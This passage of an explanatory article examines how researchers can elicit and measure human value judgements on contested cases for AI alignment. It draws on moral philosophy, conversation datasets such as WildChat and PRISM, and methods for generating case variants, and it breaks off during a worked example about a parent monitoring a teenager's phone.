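# Eliciting Human Value Judgements on Contested Cases for AI Value Alignment

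## What contested cases are and why they are used

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. For a chatbot, this mostly means training the model to give answers that people find acceptable. Often nobody doubts which answers those are. For example, an assistant should not help a stranger follow a child home. Contested cases are harder because sensible people disagree about how the assistant should answer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) divides alignment into eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into a target for training, and training the model on that target. Elicitation includes everything a researcher does to obtain a person's judgement: the case shown, the question asked and the form of answer allowed. The paper tested one elicitation procedure on a representative sample of 500 Americans,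 using three intentionally divisive prompts, one of them about abortion advice.

The reason to ask people for value judgements is that human judgement is the source of evidence about human values. A value judgement is a person's verdict on whether an act or an AI response is acceptable, or better or worse than another, as distinct from a belief about the facts. A developer could instead write the rules alone, or have a capable model infer them from the huge record of human writing. Both methods still rely on somebody's judgement, and both leave open whether the people whose values the system should follow would endorse what it does. Their endorsement matters partly by definition, because a value that no human holds is not a human value, and a response that nobody would find acceptable, even after thinking it over in good conditions, is not aligned. People can still be bad at stating their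 values, or at seeing what those values imply for a new case, so their judgements can be poor evidence.

### A parent, a teenager and a phone

Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant for help reading a teenager's private messages. The assistant could explain how to do it, decline, suggest talking to the teenager first, or ask what has happened. Which of these responses is acceptable depends on the teenager's age and other details the parent has not mentioned. The parent may have only a vague worry, or may have seen a message from an adult stranger proposing to meet. The parent may plan to read in secret or to tell the teenager, and may want to glance at the list of contacts or read every conversation. Age, evidence of danger, secrecy and intrusiveness are dimensions of the case, meaning features that can vary and may change the verdict.

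Put the bare request to a hundred people and they will probably split. Several quite different things could lie behind that split.

In a fuller version of the case, the girl is fifteen and has been withdrawn for a month, there is no sign of contact with strangers, and the parent wants to read everything without telling her. Two respondents accept this description and agree on what the parent would probably find and how the girl would react if she found out. One says the assistant should help, because a parent is responsible for a child's safety. The other says it should not, because a fifteen-year-old has a claim to a private life. They disagree about values, which makes this a contested case in the strict sense: a concrete situation on which informed people give different value judgements.

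Sometimes the conflict is within one respondent, who feels drawn to both answers and might answer differently on different days. Rawls (1971) notes in *A Theory of Justice* that one person may be torn between opposing conceptions of justice at the same time. For such a respondent the case is borderline, close to the point where their own judgement changes. Contested and borderline cases are easy to confuse because they can produce the same totals. For example, if 50 people firmly accept and 50 firmly reject, the count is the same, on average, as if 100 undecided people each chose at random.

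People may also disagree about a case because it is underdescribed. One respondent may picture a twelve-year-old and a predator, and another a seventeen-year-old and a nosy father, though the two might agree completely about both situations. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose steering AI systems with a collection of cases and public verdicts on them, and they warn that cases which lack key details or depend on unstated assumptions may make weak precedents. Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, had already criticised "bare bones" case studies in medical ethics. In one example, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis insists on wandering the hospital corridors. The reader must say whether the staff may lock him in, but isn't told how he understands his illness or what confinement would mean to him.

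Finally, people may disagree about facts. Two respondents could weigh safety against privacy in the same way and still give opposite verdicts, because one expects secret monitoring to catch a predator in time and the other expects the teenager to find out, switch to another app and stop confiding in anyone. Arras gives a similar example from the euthanasia debate, where theorists who agree on their whole moral theory can still disagree about how likely a more permissive policy is to end badly.

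One rough way to sort these disagreements is by what would resolve them. If adding a detail such as the child's age is enough, the case was underdescribed. If evidence that both sides trust is enough, the dispute was factual. A respondent who is torn may give a different answer when asked again. Any disagreement that remains is about values, though measuring it in real survey data is harder than this method suggests. The distinction matters because an assistant can ask a follow-up question when a detail is missing and offer better information when the dispute is factual, but neither helps when the people it serves know the facts and still want different things from it.

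### Where the verdict changes

A person's value boundary is the set of cases where their judgement changes from acceptable to unacceptable. For example, respondents might judge whether an AI assistant should help someone secretly read all of a withdrawn child's messages, with only the child's age varying between cases. A respondent who accepts the help up to age thirteen and rejects it from fourteen has a boundary between thirteen and fourteen on the age dimension.

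For a group the definition runs through the acceptance share, the fraction of respondents who judge a given case acceptable. Write *x* for a fully described case and *p*(*x*) for its acceptance share:

*p*(*x*) = (respondents who judge *x* acceptable) / (respondents asked about *x*)

The group's value boundary is the set of cases where *p*(*x*) = 1/2. The threshold of one half is a convention that marks where the majority view changes. It does not imply that the majority is right.

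Easy cases say very little about where this boundary lies. Here are invented acceptance shares for two groups, with everything but age held constant:

| Child's age | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 97% |
| 11 | 80% | 92% |
| 13 | 50% | 78% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% |
| 17 | 4% | 4% |

A researcher who asked only about seven-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds would find no difference between the groups. The answers would show that the majority view changes somewhere between those ages, but not that it changes two years later in one group than in the other. If the shares fall steadily between the ages in the table, an assistant that helps the parent of a fourteen-year-old does what most of group B accepts and most of group A rejects.

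With two or more dimensions, the boundary becomes a curve or a surface, and its shape shows the trade-offs between considerations, such as how much evidence of danger makes up for two more years of age, or whether telling the child excuses a more thorough search. Easy cases don't show these trade-offs because all the considerations support the same judgement, as when a small child is in real danger and the check is brief and open, or when the child is nearly adult, nothing is wrong and the parent wants to read everything in secret. Only cases where considerations conflict show how much weight each one has.

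A group's boundary is not necessarily the boundary of a typical member. If half of a group switches from acceptance to rejection just after age ten and the other half just after sixteen, exactly half the group accepts at every age from eleven to sixteen. The group's boundary then covers that whole range, even though every member may be certain of their judgement at thirteen.

### Why principles are not enough

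General principles don't settle cases in which they conflict. Many people would agree with both "parents should protect their children" and "teenagers deserve privacy", but the two conflict in the parent's request, and neither principle determines which should take priority. Asking people for principles would still take less effort than asking about cases, because one principle covers many cases. Developers already work from principles. Feng and colleagues report that companies tune models towards broad requirements, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, or train them against a written list of rules called a constitution.

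Principles can conflict, and they also need a lot of interpretation before anyone can apply them to a case, as Arras shows. Doctors who agree to act in the "best interests" of a severely impaired newborn may mean that life itself is good, that only pleasure and pain count, or that a life needs some measure of dignity and flourishing. People can also disagree about how to describe the act. Some may call withdrawing tube feeding a killing, and others the merciful end of a useless treatment. What the parent has in mind could similarly be called "supervision" or "spying", and the choice of word partly decides which principle applies.

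One response is to write better principles. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whose proposal Arras discusses, wants ethicists to specify an abstract norm step by step, adding exceptions until it covers the particular case. Arras objects that this redescribes the problem, since people must weigh the same competing considerations to choose the exceptions. The objection seems right for a rule like "do not help a parent read messages in secret unless there is serious evidence of danger". People had to judge cases to decide that the rule should mention secrecy and danger, and will have to judge more to decide what counts as serious.

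Principles are still needed. Verdicts on past cases can guide a new case only if it resembles them, and judging resemblance requires some view about which features matter. Feng and colleagues therefore offer cases as a complement to written principles. Two traditions in ethics offer fuller accounts of how cases and principles fit together.

### Casuistry

Casuistry is reasoning from paradigm cases. Jonsen and Toulmin (1988) argue in *The Abuse of Casuistry* that moral understanding consists primarily in recognising typical examples of cruelty or kindness, truth-telling or lying, whose merits a small child can see at once. The casuist starts from such an example and moves to harder cases, checking at each step what has changed and whether the change matters.

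In Arras's example, the paradigm of wrongful research is the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, from which one takes the principle that researchers need their subjects' free and informed consent. A nursing home director now wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, and these patients cannot consent. To decide how much weight the consent principle carries here, the casuist compares who the subjects are in each case, what the researchers do to them, where, and when. Filming meals in a regulated home, with the family's consent and an ethics committee's oversight, may be so different from the Nazi experiments that the study is permissible even without the patients' consent.

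The parent's request falls between a clear case of justified monitoring and a clear case of unjustified monitoring. In the first, a parent checks a seven-year-old's tablet after a stranger has asked the child to meet. In the second, a parent secretly reads a seventeen-year-old's messages to a counsellor out of curiosity. The fifteen-year-old's case resembles the first because something may be wrong, but it resembles the second in her age and the secrecy.

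Stephen Toulmin's confidence in the method came partly from working in the mid-1970s with a United States commission on the ethics of research with human subjects, which he recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982). Five of its eleven members were scientists and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, and onlookers expected them to disagree. Instead, they came close to agreement on almost every detailed recommendation, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They were surer of these shared verdicts than of their reasons for them, and when they asked themselves which principles justified the results, Catholics cited Catholic principles and humanists cited humanist ones.

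That is a good reason to ask about cases, but it is one participant's recollection of eleven people who argued face to face over a long period. It does not show that strangers answering a questionnaire would converge, especially on contested cases, which are by definition cases where informed people still disagree. Casuistry also leaves a gap here because, as Arras notes, placing a case in one line of precedents rather than another requires some norm of relevance, stated or not. Two people can agree on every paradigm case and still disagree about the fifteen-year-old, because one thinks her age is the feature that matters and the other thinks it is her withdrawal.

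### Reflective equilibrium, and the worry about prejudice

Rawls treats both principles and judgements about cases as open to revision. In his procedure, a person starts with convictions held with great confidence, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and treats them as provisional fixed points. The person then looks for principles that yield those convictions and also give guidance where the person is unsure. Some principles and judgements will usually conflict, and the person must then either change the principle or withdraw the judgement. By repeating these revisions, the person may reach a state in which principles and judgements agree, which Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. He does not expect it to be permanent, since a new case can upset it.

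Suppose a respondent believes that parents may read their child's messages only when there is evidence of danger. When asked about a seven-year-old's tablet, she finds a routine check acceptable, so she revises her principle to account for age. Later she notices that she approved of secretly reading a fifteen-year-old daughter's messages but disapproved of reading a son's in an otherwise identical case. She can't find a principle she is willing to defend that justifies the difference, so this time she changes one of her judgements instead of her principle.

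Rawls held that the best account of a person's sense of justice matches the judgements they hold in reflective equilibrium, rather than the ones they started with. A survey that records one quick verdict per case therefore collects only the starting judgements.

The daughter and the son also illustrate the standard objection that a verdict on a case may reflect nothing better than prejudice. Singer (2005) makes a version of this objection in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*. Many people reject utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, because it clashes with their intuitions about cases. Singer argues that understanding the heuristics, or mental short cuts, at work in moral judgement undermines this reason for rejecting utilitarianism, and that philosophers should not test moral theories by reflective equilibrium.

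Rawls answered the general worry long before Singer wrote, by counting only considered judgements. He sets aside verdicts that people give with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the outcome. His earlier article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), is stricter. The judge must know the facts of the case, have heard all sides, try to allow for his own biases, and feel certain of his verdict. The conflict of interests must be real, not hypothetical, and competent judges must by and large agree. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way, and a third cannot say, none of their verdicts qualifies.

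Applied in full, that list would rule out the study of contested cases, because they always divide people, are often hypothetical, and, when borderline, leave people uncertain. Rawls wanted judgements that were likely to be correct so that he could base principles on them. Someone aligning an AI system also needs to know where people are divided or unsure, because users will bring those requests to the assistant anyway. The conditions on circumstances still work well enough for this purpose. Respondents should have the facts and time to think, and a parent should not be asked to judge a quarrel with their own child. Agreement and certainty, however, should be measured rather than required, because requiring them would exclude the disagreement and doubt that the study is meant to find.

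Even the full list does not answer the objection. A calm, well-informed person with nothing to gain can be completely certain of a prejudice, and if the prejudice is common enough, competent judges will agree on it. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends considered judgements by arguing that the wider process, which brings in background theories and other people's beliefs, clears them of bias. That defence depends on whether the respondent encounters the comparison between the daughter and the son after her first verdict, and whether her judgement holds once she does.

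## What existing conversation data can and cannot show

People have brought millions of requests to AI assistants, and they have argued online about each other's conduct for much longer. Researchers can search these records for contested cases like the parent's request instead of inventing every case, but the records are a poor way to find out where people's judgements about such a case change.

### Logs, disputes and preference datasets

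Chat logs are the most direct record of what people want from AI assistants. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. They gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released another million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 on a website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side.

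Public disputes are different because they come with verdicts. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with one of five labels: the poster is at fault, the other side is, everybody is, nobody is, or the post leaves out needed information. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) made a large collection of these posts public, and later projects have gathered newer ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), for instance, covers 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and gives each a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity.

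A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate responses and human choices among them, which developers use to train or test models. Many such datasets contain little information about who made the choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected this information from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI systems to behave. The researchers then asked for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something people in their community, culture or country would disagree about.

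In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation. In total, 1,396 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies to 27,172 messages. Each rating is linked to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can check whether, for example, religious and non-religious people preferred different responses.

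### Mining the data for disagreement

A researcher can find contested cases in any of these sources by grouping similar prompts, measuring disagreement within each group, and keeping the groups where new raters also disagree.

A language model first converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups prompts with similar embeddings. Zheng and colleagues did this with the user messages from 100,000 English conversations. They formed 20 clusters and had GPT-4 name the topic of each from the 100 messages nearest its centre. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and left the other 30% as outliers.

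Topics of that size are too broad for studying value judgements. PRISM has one called "Managing Relationships", which could group a worried parent with a jealous husband. Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked for much smaller groups of nearly identical prompts. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Participants in such groups still preferred different responses, so their disagreement did not come only from asking about different things. However, each of these narrow groups contains few people.

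The next step is to measure disagreement. With *p* as the acceptance share, a simple measure is the size of the minority:

*d* = min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

The measure runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.5, when respondents split evenly. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to AITA verdicts in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. Chat logs contain no verdicts to count, so researchers must first collect them by showing the prompts to raters.

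New raters matter because a search through many groups for the most divided ones will also find groups that look divided by luck. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 groups of prompts. In 100 of them the population splits evenly, and in the other 900 it accepts the request by 80% to 20%. Ten raters judge each group, and the researcher keeps a group if four, five or six of them accept. With these invented numbers, chance alone produces roughly the following results:

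| | Evenly split groups | One-sided groups |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 |
| Kept after ten raters | 66 | 108 |
| Kept after ten new raters as well | 43 | 13 |

After one round, most of the groups that look contested are not evenly split. A second round removes nearly all of these, but the two rounds together also remove more than half of the evenly split groups the researcher wanted. More raters per group would help with both problems. With fifty raters per group and the same 40% to 60% band, nearly nine in ten of the evenly split groups would pass, compared with about one in a thousand of the one-sided groups.

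Few real cases have that many verdicts. Chen and colleagues started from 102,998 AITA posts and found only 9,998 with at least fifty usable verdicts. They chose 135 of these, deliberately favouring close votes. In 105 of the 135, the minority made up between 30% and 50% of commenters. They then gave each of 2,159 new participants two of the dilemmas and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating.

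The study was mainly about social influence. Some participants saw how Reddit had voted and then answered again. Of those who had sided with Reddit's majority, 7.9% changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 27.3% of those who had sided with the minority and 15.9% overall. These figures imply that about 41% of the first verdicts agreed with Reddit's minority. If participants had split exactly as Reddit did, that share would have been between 23% and 46%, given how the researchers chose the dilemmas. So the disagreement seems to have recurred among new people, at least on average. It may not have recurred for every dilemma, so a researcher would need to check each one before calling it contested.

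The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on the forum's own counts. In a control group that did not see the vote, only 5.3% changed their verdict or lost confidence between the two answers, about a third of the rate among those who saw it. AITA commenters can read earlier comments before adding their own, so the verdicts on a post are not independent. A lopsided vote may partly reflect people following the crowd, and a search for close votes would then miss some cases that divide people who answer alone.

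### Rare cases and familiar topics

Most of what people ask an AI assistant is uncontroversial. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of WildChat's English conversations by their opening prompt and found that 62% asked for help with writing, while about 19% concerned code, facts or mathematics. Only 14% asked for analysis or for an explanation of a decision, and most of those requests are probably uncontroversial too. In PRISM, participants who could talk about anything leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture, but turned to abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict when the researchers asked for controversial topics.

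Even a huge log may therefore contain very few useful versions of a given case. Suppose that one conversation in 5,000 comes from a parent who wants to read a child's messages, that one in ten of these parents mentions the child's age, and that one in five says what prompted the worry. A million conversations would then contain 200 such requests and, if the two details are independent, four that mention both. These numbers are invented, but for any contested case, each further detail that matters to the verdict leaves fewer matching conversations.

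Collecting more conversations helps only to a limited extent, because the extra data mostly repeats what the researcher already has. Ten million conversations would yield 40 requests that mention both details, along with 1,440 that mention neither.

The same kinds of dispute also recur. Chen and colleagues used a classification that sorts more than 100,000 AITA posts into 47 topics, such as family, money and work. They left out the rarest topics, each below 0.8% of posts, and distressing ones such as death, race and sex. Excluding distressing topics was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it also removed some subjects on which people hold strong and opposing values. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* instead sorts disputes by their moral structure, such as unfair procedure, overreaction and failing to prevent harm. A parent may be overreacting by reading the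 messages or failing to prevent harm by leaving them alone.

Such a classification works well as a checklist for finding neglected types of case. More posts on common topics, such as wedding guest lists, would add little to it. A forum about how people treat each other also contains little about questions that arise only because an AI is involved. Suppose the teenager uses the same assistant as the parent and asks it whether anyone is reading her messages. Reddit has no long record of arguments about how the assistant should answer.

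### Features that vary together

Even if the researcher finds plenty of requests with all the relevant details, it may be impossible to tell which detail changed people's verdicts, because in real life the details occur together. This is true even of broad topics. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* finds that AITA dilemmas typically combine two topics, and that some topics are much more likely to occur together than others. Posts about family mostly end with the verdict that the poster was not at fault. This could be because commenters are more lenient about families, or because people who post about relatives have done different things from people who post about colleagues or strangers.

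Here are invented counts for 100 parents' requests:

| | Parent will tell the child | Parent will read in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Child under 13 | 48 | 2 |
| Child 13 or over | 2 | 48 |

Raters accept 80% of the requests to check a young child's messages openly and 30% of the requests to read a teenager's secretly. They might care only about age or only about secrecy. Both explanations fit 96 of the 100 requests perfectly and make different predictions only for the other four. For example, raters should accept a secret check on a young child about 80% of the time if only age matters, and about 30% of the time if only secrecy matters.

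Two requests of each sort are far too few to decide between the explanations, and those few are likely to be unusual in other ways. A parent who secretly reads a nine-year-old's messages may have just discovered something frightening, so danger becomes another possible explanation. With enough data, a statistical model can separate the effects of features that often occur together, but it can only adjust for features that somebody wrote down, and parents asking for help leave a lot out. It is easier to write the missing combinations, by taking one real request and changing one feature at a time.

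### Who is in the data

The users of these services are not a random sample. Zheng and colleagues say that most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) accordingly treats the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. It finds that adversarial and sexually explicit prompts tend to come early in a conversation. A request in this log for help with spying on a teenager could as easily come from someone checking whether the model refuses as from a worried parent.

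WildChat's sample is skewed in its own way. Zhao and colleagues hosted their chatbot on a site popular with programmers, and people shared the link on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues suspect that not requiring an account attracted people who didn't want their conversations traced to them. Two automatic filters between them flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

One sign of self-selection is that the two logs contain different mixes of requests. Coding made up 7% of the WildChat sample, whereas Zheng and colleagues report that most of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts they clustered concerned coding and software. The two teams classified prompts differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but method alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for searching both logs, reports other differences. WildChat has a distinct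 cluster of people writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has one about chemistry.

A few heavy users can also distort the counts. One prompt for getting round the safety training of OpenAI's models appears 3,903 times in WildChat, but only 211 users sent it. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, two of the twenty topic clusters contain many near-copies that a script may have submitted. The problem is worse in later WildChat data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a release that runs to July 2025 and reports huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end, so it discards everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

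This matters mainly because different people want different things from an assistant, as PRISM suggests. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, the order changed with where participants came from and what they chose to talk about. One small open model did well in the controversial conversations and badly in the unguided ones, while an early version of Claude showed the reverse. The researchers also simulated letting a random group of 100 people choose one model for everyone. When the group came only from men, or only from white participants, the choice tended to suit people outside the group less well. PRISM is also limited because its participants were English-speaking online workers and leaned white, Western and educated.

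### Requests, verdicts and missing answers

A chat log shows what a user asked and what the model replied, but not whether the reply was right. The user's later behavior may not show approval either. A parent who thanks the assistant for instructions that affect their teenager has shown only that the instructions were useful, and the log doesn't include the view of the teenager, who has the most to lose.

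AITA verdicts come closer, but commenters judge whether the poster behaved badly, not whether an assistant should have helped. A respondent could think a father was wrong to read his daughter's messages and still think an assistant should answer a question about parental controls.

The forum's verdicts also don't show how much commenters are guessing. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, two of the five labels, that the poster is or is not at fault, account for 98.6% of all evaluations, so commenters asked for more information in at most 1.4%, although every post is one person's account of a quarrel. Commenters presumably fill in the gaps, and some of their disagreement must come from filling them differently. Researchers who select the posts with the closest votes will collect this kind of disagreement along with real conflicts of value. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent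 Debate* (2025), for example, starts from 3,272 posts and keeps the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. This quickly yields difficult material for testing models, but each post would need a closer look before it could count as contested in the strict sense.

Preference datasets record judgements about an assistant's responses, but people rate the whole response, including its style. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals. Together, the features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so most of what influenced the ratings remains unknown.

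People can also choose only among the responses they are shown. If all four candidates decline to help the parent and recommend an honest talk, a respondent who thinks the assistant should help has no way to show it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often people face this kind of limited choice in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

The researchers first needed to know what people would choose from a properly varied set of responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and each participant saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four responses. Three were hand-picked so that two expressed opposite values and one struck a balance, and the fourth was the ordinary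 output of Meta's Llama model.

For most prompts, the opposite values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. A choice scored 1 if the response favoured secular-rational or self-expression values, 0 if it favoured traditional or survival values, and 0.5 if it was balanced. A person's position on each scale was the average of their scores on it. Most people were near the middle, but in all five countries a substantial number leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of values.

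The researchers then put the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o score the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers. These matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by finding the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. This method favors the models because it also counts people who lean further in those directions than any of the models do.

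This uniformity limits what a preference dataset can reveal, because developers usually get their candidate responses by running a model several times. Only 15% of sets of four such responses included a traditional answer, and only 30% included a survival-minded one. Raising the models' "temperature", a setting that makes their choice of words more random, did not reliably help, since more random wording can still express the same values.

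As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one type of response in a set should make another of the same type less likely. They ask a single model to write four responses at once and tell it that these should "represent diverse values". The instruction does not mention religion or security, yet coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%.

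To see whether this affects what a model can learn, they took the prompts from PRISM and compared three sets of candidate responses: independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one model. For each set, an AI judge repeatedly picked the response closer to a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. They counted how often the trained model expressed the value better than the untrained one. With either set of independent answers, it did so little more than half the time, which is close to chance. With the negatively correlated answers, it did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of candidates matters, but not that the trained models would satisfy real people, because the same AI judge made the choices and graded the results.

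Zhang and colleagues then collected real human choices in a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two thirds of them are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is the dataset's most useful feature for studying contested cases. In PRISM, only one person rated the responses to each prompt, so Kirk and colleagues had to search for near-duplicates. With ten or more people per prompt, a researcher can measure disagreement directly, though a count of ten is still noisy, as the invented example above shows.

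Negatively correlated sampling is easy and clearly better than repeated independent sampling, but it does not guarantee a complete set of answers. Four in ten sets still had no traditional answer. The two scales also measure only part of what people care about, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Four responses to the parent could differ clearly in how traditional they are, yet none might include a question about what has happened. For a contested case, someone still has to check that the set includes each serious answer.

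### What logs are good for

Logs are much more useful for studying what an assistant does. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expresses in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response relied mainly on interpretation rather than facts. Claude itself then labelled the values that the assistant expressed or implied, and any values that the user stated outright. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

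The resulting list contained 3,307 values expressed by the assistant and 2,483 stated by users. The most common were unsurprising for an assistant, with helpfulness appearing in 23% of the conversations and professionalism in almost as many. Less common values depended heavily on the task. Claude was especially likely to express "healthy boundaries" when it gave relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when it discussed controversial events. A questionnaire could not have produced these results. A developer could use the same method to see whether Claude stresses safety or privacy when parents ask about their children's phones.

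It could not show the developer which of the two Claude ought to stress. Huang and colleagues found that Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of the conversations. This figure is a poor estimate of how often contested cases arise, because these conversations were mostly attempts to get harmful or explicit content, where many people would agree with the refusal, and because many contested requests probably meet no resistance at all. To protect privacy, the method also drops any feature that appears in only one or a few conversations, so an unusual dilemma may be missing from the results.

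For someone who wants to elicit judgements, logs have two main uses. One is to supply seed cases, which researchers then vary. Real requests differ from the ones researchers make up. Zhao and colleagues note that users often don't say clearly what they want and need more than one exchange to get it. A realistic parent may write one vague line and mention the girl's age only when the assistant asks. AITA posts are a useful complement because people defending themselves include the background they think is relevant. Chen and colleagues took their seed cases from Reddit posts, then collected new verdicts under controlled conditions. Anyone who does the same with private chats should first change the details that could identify a family.

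The other use of conversation data is to estimate how often each situation comes up, which helps a researcher decide how to use respondents' time. If far more parents ask about fourteen-year-olds than about seven-year-olds, it makes sense to ask more questions about fourteen-year-olds. If nearly all of them leave out the child's age, the request without an age deserves its own study, because the assistant will usually have to answer that version. Since the two big logs differ so much, it is safer to count users rather than conversations and to check the figure in more than one source. Even a rough figure is enough to distinguish everyday situations from ones researchers have only imagined.

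## Building cases by varying one feature at a time

A seed case from a log or a forum contains only the details its author mentioned. To find out which details change people's verdicts, a researcher has to write other versions of the case. *Case Repositories*, by Feng and colleagues, proposes a four-step procedure for writing them and works through an example in which people ask an AI system for legal advice.

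### From seed cases to variants

They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, and edited some for clarity and anonymity. In one case, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American players says that the company sells advertising space and user data, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

To find the dimensions, the researchers next held six online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. Most were practising lawyers from the United States and Britain. They discussed the seed cases alongside five kinds of response: a warning that the question breaks the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. The experts explained which kinds they would be happy for a member of the public to receive, and why. For the game company,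 their choice depended on where the company operates, whether its advertisers also collect data, whether any players are minors, what kind of data the company holds, and the wording of its terms of service.

For the case of a parent who wants to read a teenager's messages, the experts might be child psychologists and family lawyers, though parents and teenagers probably know things about phones that neither group does. Consulting a wide range of people is worthwhile because a dimension that nobody mentions at this stage will stay fixed in every case, so the study can't detect its effect.

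GPT-4 then wrote the variants from a starting case, one dimension and a step size *n*. A larger *n* means more cases with smaller differences between them. With *n* = 3 and the advertisers' data collection as the dimension, GPT-4 wrote one version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data separately, and one in which they share it with the company.

These three versions also differ in ways nobody asked for. The company has "a wide user base" in one, "millions of users" in another and "a large footprint" in the third. All three also replace the owner's open question about legal strategy with one about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. If a respondent wants a more cautious answer when advertisers share data, part of the reason could be that the company sounds bigger. It is safer to have the model fill in one phrase and keep the rest of the text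 fixed, especially when a researcher generates thousands of variants and can't read them all closely.

In the last step, members of the public judge and repair the cases. A crowd worker sees a case with the five responses and rates each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Workers can also edit a case, or change the dimension or step size and generate it again. The repaired case then goes back for judgement. Feng and colleagues had not yet settled on a rule for when to stop.

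Their paper sets out a process and illustrates it with preliminary examples. It does not report what the public decided, or whether the cases improved a model's behaviour. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment methods with theories of how judges decide, nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model.

In *Case Law Grounding*, two of the same researchers, Chen and Zhang (2023), tested the related idea that decided cases guide new decisions better than written rules do. They asked 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups to rate posts for toxicity. Participants worked either from written guidelines or from similar past cases, marking the ones they considered precedents. Language models did the same tasks. In four of the five groups, decisions were more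 accurate with past cases than with guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. The improvement was significant only when the marked precedents determined the decision instead of just informing it. A method that relies this heavily on precedents needs decided cases similar to each new one, and variants could supply them. However, Chen and Zhang used real comments and posts, so their results don't show that invented variants would work as well.

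Several of the *Case Repositories* researchers were later part of a small group of outside researchers who organised 19 online workshops with OpenAI for a similar purpose. In these workshops, described in *PolicyPad* (2025), nine experts in clinical mental health classified example user queries and designed policies for how a model should respond.

### Minimal pairs and graded series

The simplest use of a dimension is a minimal pair, two cases that differ in that dimension only. Suppose a parent writes to the assistant:

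> My daughter is 15. She has been withdrawn for about a month, but I have seen no sign that she is in touch with strangers. I want to read all the messages on her phone, and I will tell her before I do. How can I do that?

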